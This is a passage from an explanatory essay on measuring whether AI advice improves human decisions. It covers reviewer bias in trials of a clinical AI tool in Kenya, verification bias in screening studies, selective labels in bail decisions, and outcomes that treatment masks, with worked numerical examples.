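AI advice can improve what a health worker writes without improving what they do, and a reviewer who sees only the writing may credit the AI with better decisions. Suppose the AI in the running example changed no decisions, so that people missed 60 of the 200 problems with or without it. Reviewers spot all 60 errors, but they also count some of the 140 correct decisions as errors because the notes don't justify them. If they do this to 28 decisions in the unaided group and 14 in the AI group, they will report 88 errors without AI and 74 with it. Better notes alone would then produce a 16% fall in reported errors, the same as the fall in diagnostic errors in Korom and colleagues' study.

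Several findings from Kenya fit this explanation. At the end of Korom and colleagues' study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. The largest improvement by far was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%, but a reviewer can't tell whether the officer didn't ask a question or didn't write down the answer. In the later trial, the odds ratio for a comprehensive note was 1.68, almost the same as those for diagnosis and treatment. The reviewers may have let their general impression of each record influence all three ratings, although a tool that improved all three equally would give the same result.

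The larger treatment gains in GPT-4.1's ratings also raise suspicion. Korom and colleagues suggest that they may reflect Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. Clinicians with AI Consult could change a record until the red signal disappeared, and Penda told each of them how they ranked on visits that ended with a red signal. GPT-4.1, a second OpenAI model, then graded the records. Its ratings matched the doctors' ratings slightly more often than the doctors' matched each other's, but that doesn't rule out a bias towards one group, as Crayton's study of chatbots showed.

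Other evidence shows that the AI changed more than the writing. Korom and colleagues' reviewers found fewer inappropriate medicines in the AI group, and the officers spent longer on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0), though some of that time may have gone into typing. In Nigeria, the changed prescriptions were changes to the plan itself. But these findings show only that decisions changed. The Nigerian laboratory results, which don't depend on how well anyone writes, give little sign that the decisions improved.

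Agweyu and colleagues also checked some decisions against fixed criteria, which leave less room for a reviewer's general impression. They found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition. This casts some doubt on the reviewers' favourable ratings, but many of the comparisons were small. The odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86 (confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55), so correct use could have improved or declined substantially.

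We can't tell from either Kenyan study how much of the reviewers' preference came from better notes. To find out, researchers would need to use evidence the AI couldn't have altered, such as recordings of the consultations, or have someone rewrite both groups' notes in the same style before the review.

### Rare failures and short follow-up

The lack of a clear effect on patients doesn't show that the record reviewers were wrong. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, a very large effect. If failures instead fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier Penda study, the odds ratio would be about 0.87, well inside the trial's confidence interval. Detecting such a fall would take roughly 130,000 patients under the trial's own assumptions about statistical power and clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gave Michigan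 Public a similar figure of about 139,000 for detecting a meaningful difference.

Even a real improvement in decisions may change outcomes very little. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, told the University of Birmingham that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better by themselves. Korom and colleagues' reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone said they weren't feeling better. Either most of these errors did no harm within eight days, or the reviewers were too strict, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

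Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of quality. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for further care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients given inappropriate medicines may have been satisfied because they got what they wanted. If so, AI advice that reduces needless antibiotic prescribing could lead more patients to go elsewhere and appear to have made care worse.

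### Disagreement about long-term risk

Some of the disagreement over the 59 Nigerian patients may be about what counts as good care. Abaluck and colleagues read through the cases and concluded that much of it concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. Health workers had changed these patients' plans because of the AI's advice, and the record reviewers thought the changes more valuable than the examining doctors did. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease, but the paper's example of the AI's advice begins with the blood pressure of a patient who had come about her leg.

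The record reviewers had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, so they may have understood the future risks better. The examining doctors had met the patients and may have doubted that more treatment would work or felt the patients had more urgent needs.

The examining doctors may also have taken long-term risk seriously. They saw a risk of long-term harm in about 47% of the unassisted plans, compared with the reviewers' 20%, and they credited the AI with nearly as large a reduction, 6.5 points compared with 8.4. The two groups differed more over short-term harm. With 59 patients, none of these comparisons is precise.

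A 14-day follow-up like the one in Kenya couldn't settle the matter, because high blood pressure usually does its damage over years. Longer follow-up of the Nigerian patients wouldn't settle it either. For ethical reasons, every patient received the on-site doctor's treatment, so nobody can observe what would have happened under either of the health worker's plans.

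## What happens when only flagged cases are checked

Korom and colleagues picked records for review at random, so the AI's signal did not affect which visits their reviewers saw. In many studies, researchers can't select cases at random. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the definitive test is often too invasive or expensive to give everyone in a screening trial, so researchers reserve it for people who screened positive.

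Checking only flagged cases is a form of partial verification, in which only some cases get the reference standard and the flag or the decision determines which ones. Error rates calculated from those cases are subject to verification bias, which can make an omission error rate of 60% appear to be 0%.

### Three ways of choosing which cases to check

Suppose the researchers in the running example have a perfect reference standard but can't apply it to all 10,000 cases. They might verify only the 346 cases on which people acted, as a hospital does when it biopsies only the patients a radiologist has recalled. Or they might verify all 753 cases that the AI flagged or people acted on. In both designs, they calculate the rates from the verified cases alone. In a third design, they review only the 520 cases on which the person and the AI disagreed, and presume that both were right wherever they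 agreed.

| | True rate | Acted-on cases only | Flagged or acted-on cases | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases verified | 10,000 | 346 | 753 | 520 |
| Omission errors | 30/50 (60%) | 0/20 (0%) | 0/20 (0%) | 0/20 (0%) |
| Commission errors | 98/490 (20%) | 98/98 (100%) | 98/490 (20%) | 0/392 (0%) |
| Rejected correct flags | 15/150 (10%) | 0/135 (0%) | 15/150 (10%) | 15/248 (6%) |
| Sensitivity | 155/200 (77.5%) | 155/155 (100%) | 155/170 (91%) | 253/268 (94%) |
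| Specificity | 9,609/9,800 (98%) | 0/191 (0%) | 392/583 (67%) | 9,639/9,732 (99%) |

If the researchers verify only the cases people acted on, they can't find any missed problems, because a missed problem is one nobody acted on. They also lose the 392 false flags that people rightly ignored. Only the 98 false flags that people followed remain, so the commission error rate appears to be 100%.

Verifying the flagged cases too gives correct rates for everything that can happen after a flag, including 20% for commission errors and 10% for rejected correct flags. But the omission errors are still missing, so sensitivity appears to be 91% instead of 77.5%. This is probably the most misleading figure in the table, because it looks like a good result. A researcher who calculates an omission error rate of 0/20 or a specificity of 0% will suspect that something is wrong.

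All three designs give an omission error rate of 0% because they skip the 9,247 double-negative cases. Skipping them is understandable, since only about one in 308 contains an omission error.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

Reviewing only disagreements saves work, as it does for expert panels, but leaves shared mistakes uncorrected. In the running example, people and the AI agree on 9,480 of the 10,000 cases. They are both right on 9,352 of these and both wrong on the other 128.

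The other 128 errors are the 30 omission errors and the 98 commission errors. In both kinds, the person agreed with wrong advice, so a review of disagreements misses them all. It finds only the 15 correct flags that people rejected and the 93 false alarms they raised unprompted.

The design also rewards people for copying the AI. If everyone in the running example always followed the AI's advice, they would make 50 omission errors and 490 commission errors. The researchers would have no disagreements to review, so they would report that neither the people nor the AI had made any mistakes.

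Researchers who study medical tests call a similar procedure discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect reference standard, then use a further test to settle only the cases where the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased.

Researchers still look for errors in radiology by reviewing only the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagree. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, ran commercial software on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals after radiologists had signed their reports. The software compared the abnormalities it detected in each image with the report and flagged possible omissions in 5,289 cases. A radiologist employed by the software's vendor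 reviewed these cases, spending an average of about three seconds on each, and judged that 47 contained an important missed finding. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35, or 0.1% of all the X-rays.

Topff and colleagues call this number very low. It is a minimum, because nobody reviewed the X-rays that the software did not flag. In the running example, the same audit of the unaided group would find 35 of its 60 misses. The other 25 would stay hidden because the AI misses them too.

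Such an audit becomes less informative once people start working with the same AI. In the group with AI, it would find only 15 of the 45 misses. A hospital that ran the audit before and after introducing the AI would therefore see misses fall from 35 to 15 (57%), when they had actually fallen from 60 to 45 (25%).

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans with the AI's findings. The radiologists could see the AI's output while they wrote their reports. The reports matched the AI's findings completely on 104 scans and differed on 546, often over the size or position of a nodule. An experienced chest radiologist reviewed those 546 and agreed with the original report in all but two.

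The study describes no such review of the 104 matching scans, so a nodule missed by both the AI and the radiologist would have counted as agreement. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the AI's output may have made the radiologists agree with it more often. The harm is limited here because complete matches made up only 16% of the scans, compared with about 95% of cases in the running example. The reviewer's verdicts are a greater concern. He sided with his colleague 544 times out of 546, and he could see both the AI's output and the colleague's report when he did so.

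### Which way the rates move

In studies of medical tests, doctors usually verify positive results more often than negative ones. If researchers then analyse only the verified patients, they overestimate the test's sensitivity and underestimate its specificity. The same bias arises in scoring people's decisions when the cases they act on are checked more often than the cases they don't, and only the checked cases are analysed.

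*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. A test detects 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy people. Researchers verify everyone who tests positive and a tenth of those who test negative. The verified group includes all 80 detected cases but only 2 of the 20 missed ones, so sensitivity appears to be 80/82, or 98%, instead of 80%. It also includes all 90 false positives but only 81 of the 810 true negatives, so specificity appears to be 81/171, or 47%, instead of 90%.

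The size of the error in sensitivity depends on two shares. Let a be the share of detected problems that researchers verify, b the share of missed problems that they verify, and Se the true sensitivity. Then:

apparent sensitivity = Se·a / (Se·a + (1 − Se)·b)

The apparent sensitivity equals the true sensitivity when a and b are the same and exceeds it when a is larger. In Alonzo's example, a is 1 and b is 0.1. In the running example, b is 0 if researchers verify only the cases people acted on, so the apparent sensitivity is 100% however many problems people miss. Specificity follows the same formula, with the clear cases that people left alone replacing the detected problems and false alarms replacing the missed problems.

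Real studies show changes of this size. Alonzo describes a study of stress echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart under exertion, in 487 emergency patients with chest pain. Doctors checked the heart's arteries directly in 50 of the 80 patients with a positive scan, but in only 28 of the 407 with a negative one. Among these 78 patients, the scan's sensitivity was 74% and its specificity 65%. A standard correction changes these figures to 24% and 94%. The uncorrected figures cannot both be right for all 487 patients, whatever the disease status of the 409 who weren't checked. Pavlou and colleagues describe a nuclear heart scan whose sensitivity fell from 98% to 65% after correction, while its specificity rose from 13% to 67%.

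Some measures stay accurate under partial verification. In Alonzo's example, 47% of people with a positive result have the disease, whether the researchers count everyone or only those they verified. In the running example, 155 of the 346 acted-on cases (45%) have a problem, and a study that verifies only those cases will get this figure right. It can therefore report accurately how often action was justified, but not how often people failed to act when they should have.

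A single summary measure can hide the bias completely. Researchers often combine sensitivity and specificity into the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a positive result in people with and without the disease. In Alonzo's example, this ratio is 36 with either full or partial verification, because the distortions in sensitivity and specificity cancel out. Pavlou and colleagues cite two reviews that looked for an effect of partial verification on the ratio. Studies with partial verification had ratios 1.1 times those of other studies in one review and 1.0 times in the other, which is no clear difference. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that opposing effects on sensitivity and specificity may explain this. If so, the reviews are no reason to trust the sensitivity or specificity reported in a study with partial verification.

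The usual direction of the bias depends on what researchers do with the unverified cases. If they presume these are clear, as most screening studies do after a period of follow-up, specificity hardly changes. In the running example, researchers who verify the 346 acted-on cases and presume the other 9,654 are clear will report the correct specificity of 98%, but their sensitivity will still be 100%. Glueck, Lamb and colleagues (2009), in *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests*, found much the same in a mathematical model of cancer screening, where sensitivity was strongly inflated and specificity was only slightly too low.

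Sensitivity can even appear too low if missed problems are more likely to be verified than detected ones. Suppose the researchers verify a random 40% of the acted-on cases, which include 62 of the 155 detected problems. They also verify 200 of the 9,654 cases that people left alone, choosing patients who came back with symptoms, and these include all 45 missed problems. Sensitivity then appears to be 62/107, or 58%, when it is really 77.5%, even though the researchers verified acted-on cases about 20 times as often as the rest.

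This may also affect the corrected figures for stress echocardiography. The correction assumes that the 28 patients whose arteries doctors checked despite a negative scan were typical of all 407. Fifteen of the 28 had the disease, a high share for people with a negative result, and doctors may have chosen the 28 because they looked ill. If so, the corrected sensitivity of 24% is too low. Choosing at random which negative cases to check removes this doubt. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) describes how to do this for algorithms that search health records.

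### When the comparison reverses

A biased rate might still be useful for comparing people with and without AI if the bias were the same for both, but it often differs because introducing an AI changes which cases get checked. Before a hospital has the software, it may investigate only the patients its doctors recall. Afterwards, it may also check every AI flag that a doctor dismissed.

In the running example, this change would reverse the result. The unaided group acted on 140 of the 200 problems, but its sensitivity would appear to be 100% if the researchers verified only the cases it acted on. For the group with AI, they would verify every case that was flagged or acted on, and sensitivity would appear to be 91%.

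| Sensitivity | True | Each group checked differently | Flagged or acted-on cases in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 140/200 (70%) | 140/140 (100%) | 140/175 (80%) |
| With AI | 155/200 (77.5%) | 155/170 (91%) | 155/170 (91%) |

The AI appears to lower sensitivity by 9 percentage points, but it actually raises sensitivity by 7.5 points. The group with AI looks worse only because the researchers found 15 of its misses by checking flagged cases, but found none of the unaided group's 60 misses.

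The last column shows what happens if the researchers also run the AI in the background on the unaided group's cases and verify every flag. The comparison then correctly shows that the AI helps, but the gain appears to be 11 points instead of 7.5. It is overstated because misses on problems that the AI failed to flag still go undetected in both groups. The comparison therefore includes the 20 misses that the flags prevented but leaves out the five that the missing flags caused.

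Counting confirmed problems gives a fairer comparison. People using the AI found 155 problems, and people without it found 140. The ratio of these counts, 1.11, equals the ratio of the true sensitivities because both groups had the same number of problems to find and the researchers verified every case that either group acted on. The counts still don't show how many problems either group missed.

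In a model by Glueck and colleagues, the worse of two screening tests appeared to be the better one. Everyone in the model has both tests, and a high score on either leads to a biopsy. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the chance that a person with the disease scores higher than a person without it. The true area was 0.64 for Test 1 and 0.70 for Test 2. But Test 1 sent 34% of people with the disease for a biopsy and Test 2 sent only 8%, and 10% of people with the disease developed symptoms during follow-up. With the disease status that researchers would observe, the area was 0.82 for Test 1 and 0.75 for Test 2.

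The counts at one cutoff show why. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and the researchers find 45 of them. Test 1 is positive for 34 of the 100, and all 34 have a biopsy, so its sensitivity appears to be 34/45, or 76%. Test 2 is positive for 43 of the 100, but only 23 of these are confirmed, partly because many of its positive scores are too low to lead to a biopsy. Its sensitivity appears to be 23/45, or 51%.

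A large trial would not help. In simulated trials with 33,000 participants, researchers would wrongly conclude that Test 1 was better 71% of the time and find no clear difference the rest of the time, so they would never reach the right answer. Glueck and colleagues found that the conclusion is generally right when both tests lead to a biopsy equally often. They therefore think the conclusion of the American trial comparing digital with film mammography is probably right, because the two methods led to similar numbers of recalls.

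### Red alerts in the Kenyan clinics

The later of the two Penda trials included a review of only flagged cases. AI Consult shows a red signal when it classifies something in the record as wrong or dangerous. Agweyu and colleagues' panel of family physicians examined 1,000 of the AI's outputs behind red signals and what the clinical officers did in response.

The panel rated 49.4% of the outputs as definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% as mostly so, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the officers' response to the advice justified in 28.4% of cases and unjustified in 71.6%.

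Most of these 716 unjustified responses must have been failures to make full use of good advice. Only 82 outputs were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses concerned advice that the panel had approved. The officers rejected the advice completely 232 times and followed it fully 195 times, so in at least 289 of the unjustified responses they followed it in part. Commission errors must have been few, because even if the officers had gone along with every unsafe output, that would be 42 cases in 1,000.

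The review covered only visits with a red signal, which appears when the AI objects to what the officer has written, so the 71.6% is still not an error rate for all of the officers' work. The panel also saw the AI's advice when it judged the officers' responses, which may have made departures from that advice look less reasonable.

The review also provides no information about omission errors, in which the officer makes a serious mistake and the signal stays green. None of the 1,000 cases was of that kind, so the results would be the same whether the AI had missed very few dangerous plans or a great many.

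The 2,000 records that the panel rated for quality presumably include visits with a green signal, so the trial may have the data to show how often the panel found a poor plan at those visits. The published results don't separate the ratings by signal colour, but Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the ratings along with the AI's signals. Other researchers may then be able to count these cases.

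### Selected cases in a Danish study

A group of decisions can have unusual sensitivity and specificity even without verification bias. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023), Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues analysed 249,402 Danish screenings, mostly the same ones as in the study by Elhakim and colleagues but with different AI software. Two radiologists had read each mammogram. When they disagreed, a third, the arbitrator, saw both opinions and decided. Arbitrators judged 7,438 screenings, or 3%.

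| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 63.5% | 97.7% |
| Second radiologist | 67.8% | 98.0% |
| Arbitrator | 91.2% | 52.5% |
| Final decision | 74.0% | 97.8% |

The arbitrators had high sensitivity and low specificity because they judged a different set of mammograms from the first two radiologists. Verification bias typically produces the same pattern, but Kühl and colleagues established the truth in the same way for all screenings, arbitrated or not, using cancer registries and up to 24 months of follow-up. If both radiologists overlooked a cancer, the mammogram normally never reached an arbitrator, so the hardest cancers didn't lower the arbitrators' sensitivity. Nearly all the healthy women's mammograms they saw had already looked suspicious to one colleague, and they didn't see the thousands of plainly normal ones that would have raised their specificity.

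The arbitrators' rates are therefore correct for the images they judged, but they don't measure how the arbitrators would read ordinary images. Similarly, in the running example, people leave alone 80% of the clear cases that the AI falsely flags and 99% of the other clear cases, and both figures are correct. Verifying more cases would correct a rate distorted by verification bias, but it would not change either of these figures.

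The arbitrators' decisions were not made with AI advice either, since Kühl and colleagues ran the software on the mammograms only afterwards. They acknowledge verification bias in the software's own results because, as in Elhakim and colleagues' study, women whom only the AI found suspicious had no further tests. With up to 24 months of follow-up, the AI and the first radiologists had almost the same sensitivity, 63.6% and 63.5%. When they also counted cancers found at the next screening or up to seven years later, the AI's sensitivity fell to 35.9% and the radiologists' to 31.5%. Some of the AI's apparent false alarms may therefore have been early cancers, though others were probably coincidences in which a new tumour appeared later.

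### How common the problem is

Petscavage, Richardson and Carr (2011), in *Verification bias an underrecognized source of error*, looked for verification bias in four radiology journals from November 2006 to October 2009. Of the 776 articles that used sensitivity or specificity as an outcome, 211 (27%) had a design that could have produced it. The share ranged from 13% to 36% across the four journals. Only 17% of the 211 acknowledged the problem. These figures don't measure how far, if at all, the results were off.

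That survey predates the current generation of AI, and newer counts cover narrower fields. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies that built AI into breast screening, covering about a million screenings, and names verification bias as the main limitation. Only seven of the studies linked women with negative screenings to a cancer registry, and the other six counted only cancers found at screening. However, the review also states that 11 of the studies included interval cancers, which is inconsistent with those counts.

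Six of the 13 studies would be 46%, but the sample is too small and the criteria too different to show that the problem has grown since 2009. Counting only cancers found at screening is also less harmful in some designs than in others. A randomised trial can still compare the number of cancers found in each group, but most of the 13 studies simulated the use of AI on old screenings, where a cancer that only the AI flagged can't count in its favour without a registry.

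Partial verification was also the most frequent source of bias in the studies covered by *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, a review of tests for thyroid nodules that a needle biopsy can't classify. Usually only surgically removed nodules had a confirmed diagnosis, so studies left out the nodules that doctors had merely monitored, most of which were presumably harmless. Researchers had often both trained and tested the AI on surgical patients. According to the review, such a system may do worse among the patients for whom doctors would use it, because fewer of them have cancer.

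## When the decision itself hides the outcome

In cancer screening, acting on a case usually leads to a biopsy, which reveals false alarms, while misses stay hidden. Bail decisions hide the opposite error. When a released defendant commits a crime, the judge's mistake is visible, but nobody can tell whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released.

Researchers can count omission errors in bail decisions, where a risk score gives no warning and the judge releases someone who then offends. They cannot count commission errors, because a judge who detains a harmless person because of a false flag leaves the same record as one who detains a dangerous person because of a correct flag.

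No reference standard can show what a detained person would have done if released, because the release never happened. Spending more money on checking wouldn't help. A tumour, by contrast, is there whether or not anyone looks for it, so researchers could in principle find it.

The selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues described in a 2017 paper of that name, arises when the decision determines which cases get an outcome, or label. It also occurs outside the courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that child-abuse hotline staff learn what a home visit would find only if they send someone.

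### The running example as bail decisions

Suppose the 10,000 cases in the running example are defendants. A case has a problem if the person would commit a crime when released, a flag is a warning from a risk score, and acting means detaining. Only 200 of the 10,000 would offend, which is far fewer than in a real court, but the arithmetic works in the same way. Researchers would see this for the judges who have the score:

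| | Released, new crime | Released, no new crime | Detained, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 392 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,217 | 113 |

The researchers can see all 30 omission errors but can't calculate the omission error rate, because they don't know how many of the 113 unflagged people in detention would have offended. If all of them would have, the rate is 30/143, or 21%, and if none would have, it is 100%. The true number is 20, so the true rate is 30/50, or 60%.

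For commission errors, even the count is missing. The 98 errors are somewhere among the 233 flagged people in detention, and the rate could be anything from 0% to 37% (233/625).

Leaving out the detained people makes matters worse, because the omission error rate then appears to be 100% and the commission error rate 0%. Researchers get the reverse when they verify only the cases people acted on.

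### Two potential outcomes for every defendant

Statisticians describe this situation with potential outcomes. Each defendant has one outcome that would follow release and another that would follow detention. Researchers can only ever observe the one that follows the judge's actual decision.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues define a judge's errors by what the defendant would do if released. Releasing someone who goes on to offend is a wrongful release, and detaining someone who would not have offended is a needless detention. They prove that a randomised trial can measure how advice changes both kinds of error, even though the number of needless detentions stays unknown.

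In such a trial, researchers decide at random in which cases the judge sees the score. Apart from chance, both groups of defendants then contain the same share of people who would not offend if released. The judge either releases or detains each of these people, so in both groups:

correct releases + needless detentions = people who would not offend

The right-hand side is the same in both groups. If the score leads to more correct releases, it must therefore lead to equally many fewer needless detentions. Researchers can count correct releases, because they see who was free and stayed out of trouble. They can also count wrongful releases directly. This gives the change in the total number of errors:

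change in errors = change in wrongful releases − change in correct releases

The two errors needn't count equally. If a needless detention is c times as bad as a wrongful release, the change in correct releases is multiplied by c.

In the running example, the calculation looks like this:

| | With score | Without score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime | 45 | 60 | −15 |
| Released, no new crime | 9,609 | 9,604 | +5 |
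| Detained | 346 | 336 | +10 |
| Needlessly detained (hidden) | 191 | 196 | −5 |

From the first two rows, the researchers can work out that the score prevented 20 errors: 15 wrongful releases and 5 needless detentions. They still don't know the total number of errors, which is 236 with the score and 256 without it, because some people would go to jail whether or not the judge saw the score, and nobody learns what they would have done if released. Both groups contain the same number of these people, so they don't affect the difference between the totals.

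The groups match exactly only in this simplified example. In a real trial with 10,000 people in each group, chance alone would typically shift the difference in correct releases by about 28, so a real change of 5 would be too small to detect.

The same reasoning can isolate commission errors. A computer can calculate the score for every defendant, including those whose score the judge never sees, so researchers can compare just the flagged cases in the two groups. Suppose each group includes 490 people whom the score falsely flags. Judges without the score correctly release 430 of them and needlessly detain 60, while judges with the score correctly release 392. The drop of 38 in correct releases means that seeing the score added 38 needless detentions. Researchers can therefore calculate the net number of commission errors caused by the score, even though they cannot identify any of the 98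 needless detentions by judges who saw it.

### What the proof assumes

The score must affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This condition fails if, for example, the judge tells a defendant about a high score and the defendant behaves more carefully as a result. Then the two groups no longer contain the same share of people who would offend if released.

*Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* describes an earlier trial in which a simple risk tool combined with phone reminders raised the share of defendants released without having to deposit money from 14% to 60%. Missed court dates did not change significantly. The reminders may have brought people to court who would otherwise have stayed away, so the result does not show that most of the earlier restrictions were needless.

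Showing a judge the score in one case must also not affect the judge's decisions in other cases. A judge who learns which factors affect the score might apply the same reasoning when no score is shown, which would make the two groups' decisions more alike and hide part of the effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied only first arrests to make such spillovers less likely.

Without a randomised trial, researchers can sometimes learn from differences between judges. If a court assigns cases almost at random, they can get some idea of how a strict judge's detainees would have behaved by looking at the people a lenient judge releases. Such studies often have to assume that a strict judge would detain everyone a lenient judge detains, an assumption the randomised trial doesn't need. They also have no outcomes to compare for any kind of defendant that every judge detains.

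### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history. It rates the risk that the person will miss court and the risk that they will commit a new crime, each on a six-level scale, and adds a warning if the risk of violent crime is high. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit.

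The judge saw the assessment in 948 randomly chosen cases and did not see it in another 943. The hidden error here is imposing cash bail on someone who would not have offended if released on a signature bond.

The judge took some notice of the advice. Decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the assessment and 75.5% with it, a rise of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. But the decisions did not become significantly more accurate. Imai (2025), in slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, gives the raw counts for new crimes:

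| | Without assessment | With assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

Wrongful releases fell by 1.1 percentage points. Correct releases rose by 0.7 points, so needless cash bail must have fallen by 0.7 points. Total errors fell by 1.7 points, calculated before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 9 points to a rise of 5 or 6.

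Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their own estimates, which also adjust for the defendants' characteristics, as relatively precise. The raw counts, however, are compatible with both a substantial benefit and a moderate harm. They may also differ slightly from the data behind the published estimates, because they imply that 28% of defendants committed a new crime, while the paper reports 25%.

An ordinary comparison would have shown only that cash bail and crime were each about equally common in both groups. It couldn't have shown whether the judge was imposing cash bail on the right people. The extra agreement with the assessment suggests that the assessment changed who got cash bail, but these data give no clear sign that the changes were improvements.

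Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a rule about when to show the assessment. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with many risk factors, and this lowered the estimated error rate by just one percentage point.

These interim results cover about half of the trial's cases and half of the planned follow-up, so some wrongful releases may still be undetected. Sooahn Shin, one of the researchers, writes in *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the team uses the data only to illustrate the method.

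### How the assessment would do on its own

No defendant's case in the trial was decided by the assessment alone, but its recommendation exists for every case, so researchers can partly work out how well it would have performed on its own.

If the judge chose a signature bond, the outcome shows whether the assessment's recommendation was right. If the judge and the assessment both favoured cash bail, the outcome is hidden, but they are either both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the comparison between them. Hidden outcomes affect the comparison only when the assessment recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail. This happened in 89 of the 943 cases where the judge wasn't shown the assessment.

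The researchers can't fill this gap, but they can calculate the best and worst possibilities. Following the assessment would have spared at most 89 people needless cash bail. In another 195 cases, the assessment recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond. Following it in those cases would have imposed needless cash bail on everyone who committed no new crime. If there were at least 90 such people, the assessment would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did, regardless of how many of the 89 needed cash bail.

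The full analysis supports this. Even under the assumption most favourable to it, the assessment led to significantly more needless cash bail than the judge. The two did not differ significantly in wrongful releases, so which one did better depends on how bad each error is. For new crimes, the judge did better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. At lower values, including 1, the trial doesn't show which was better. An earlier version of the paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The evidence did not favour the assessment at any value between 0.01 and 100.

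According to the paper's abstract, replacing the judge with the assessment makes decisions less accurate. For new crimes, the evidence for this mostly concerns needless cash bail. The assessment's overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for non-white defendants, but not for all defendants together.

The same method can test any rule that produces a recommendation for each case, even one invented after the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an older open language model, the facts the assessment used. They found that following its recommendations would also have led to much more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did.

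### When acting prevents the harm

In medicine, successful treatment can make a correct warning look false. Suppose an AI warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor gives antibiotics at once, and the patient never gets worse. A study that uses later deterioration as its reference standard will count the alert as a false alarm and the treatment as a commission error.

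Suppose the 200 problems in the running example are patients who will deteriorate without treatment, and that treatment prevents this in 80% of those who need it. Doctors with the AI treat 155 of the 200, and 124 of these stay well. If deterioration is used as the ground truth, all 124 look like patients who had nothing wrong with them.

| | True rate | Judged by deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Omission errors | 30/50 (60%) | 30/34 (88%) |
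| Commission errors | 98/490 (20%) | 206/598 (34%) |
| Sensitivity | 155/200 (77.5%) | 31/76 (41%) |

The doctors' decisions are the same in both columns. A more effective treatment would make those decisions look even worse, and a perfect treatment would make the doctors' sensitivity appear to be 0%.

This problem is easier to overlook than the one in bail because every patient has a recorded outcome, so no data seem to be missing. For treated patients, however, that is the outcome after treatment, and the study needs the outcome they would have had without treatment.

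A trial that randomly shows or hides the alerts could use the same method as in Dane County. The researchers would count only untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment can't have changed. In the group with alerts, they would find 45 who deteriorated and 9,609 who stayed well. In the group without, they would find 60 and 9,604. These figures, the same as before, correctly show 20 fewer errors with the AI. The method again requires that the alerts affect outcomes only through the decision the researchers record. If a nurse also watches a flagged patient more closely and prevents a crisis in some other way, the calculation no longer holds.

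De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in child protection, where a social worker's visit may itself make a child safer. If nothing bad happens afterwards, the decision to visit can look unnecessary.

### Re-arrest as a stand-in for crime

Random assignment doesn't solve the proxy problem that Guerdan and colleagues describe, because a trial measures errors only against the outcome it records, which for crime is usually an arrest.

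Suppose police arrest only half of the people who reoffend in the running example. On average, there then appear to be 22.5 wrongful releases with the score and 30 without it. The uncaught offenders look like correct releases, bringing those to 9,631.5 with the score and 9,634 without it. Correct releases appear to fall by 2.5, so the researchers will conclude that the score caused 2.5 more needless detentions, when it actually prevented 5. In total, the score appears to prevent 5 errors instead of 20.

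The calculation is correct, but it measures arrests rather than offending. Detaining someone who would have offended without being caught therefore counts as needless. The score led to more detentions of such people, and those detentions count against it in the trial.

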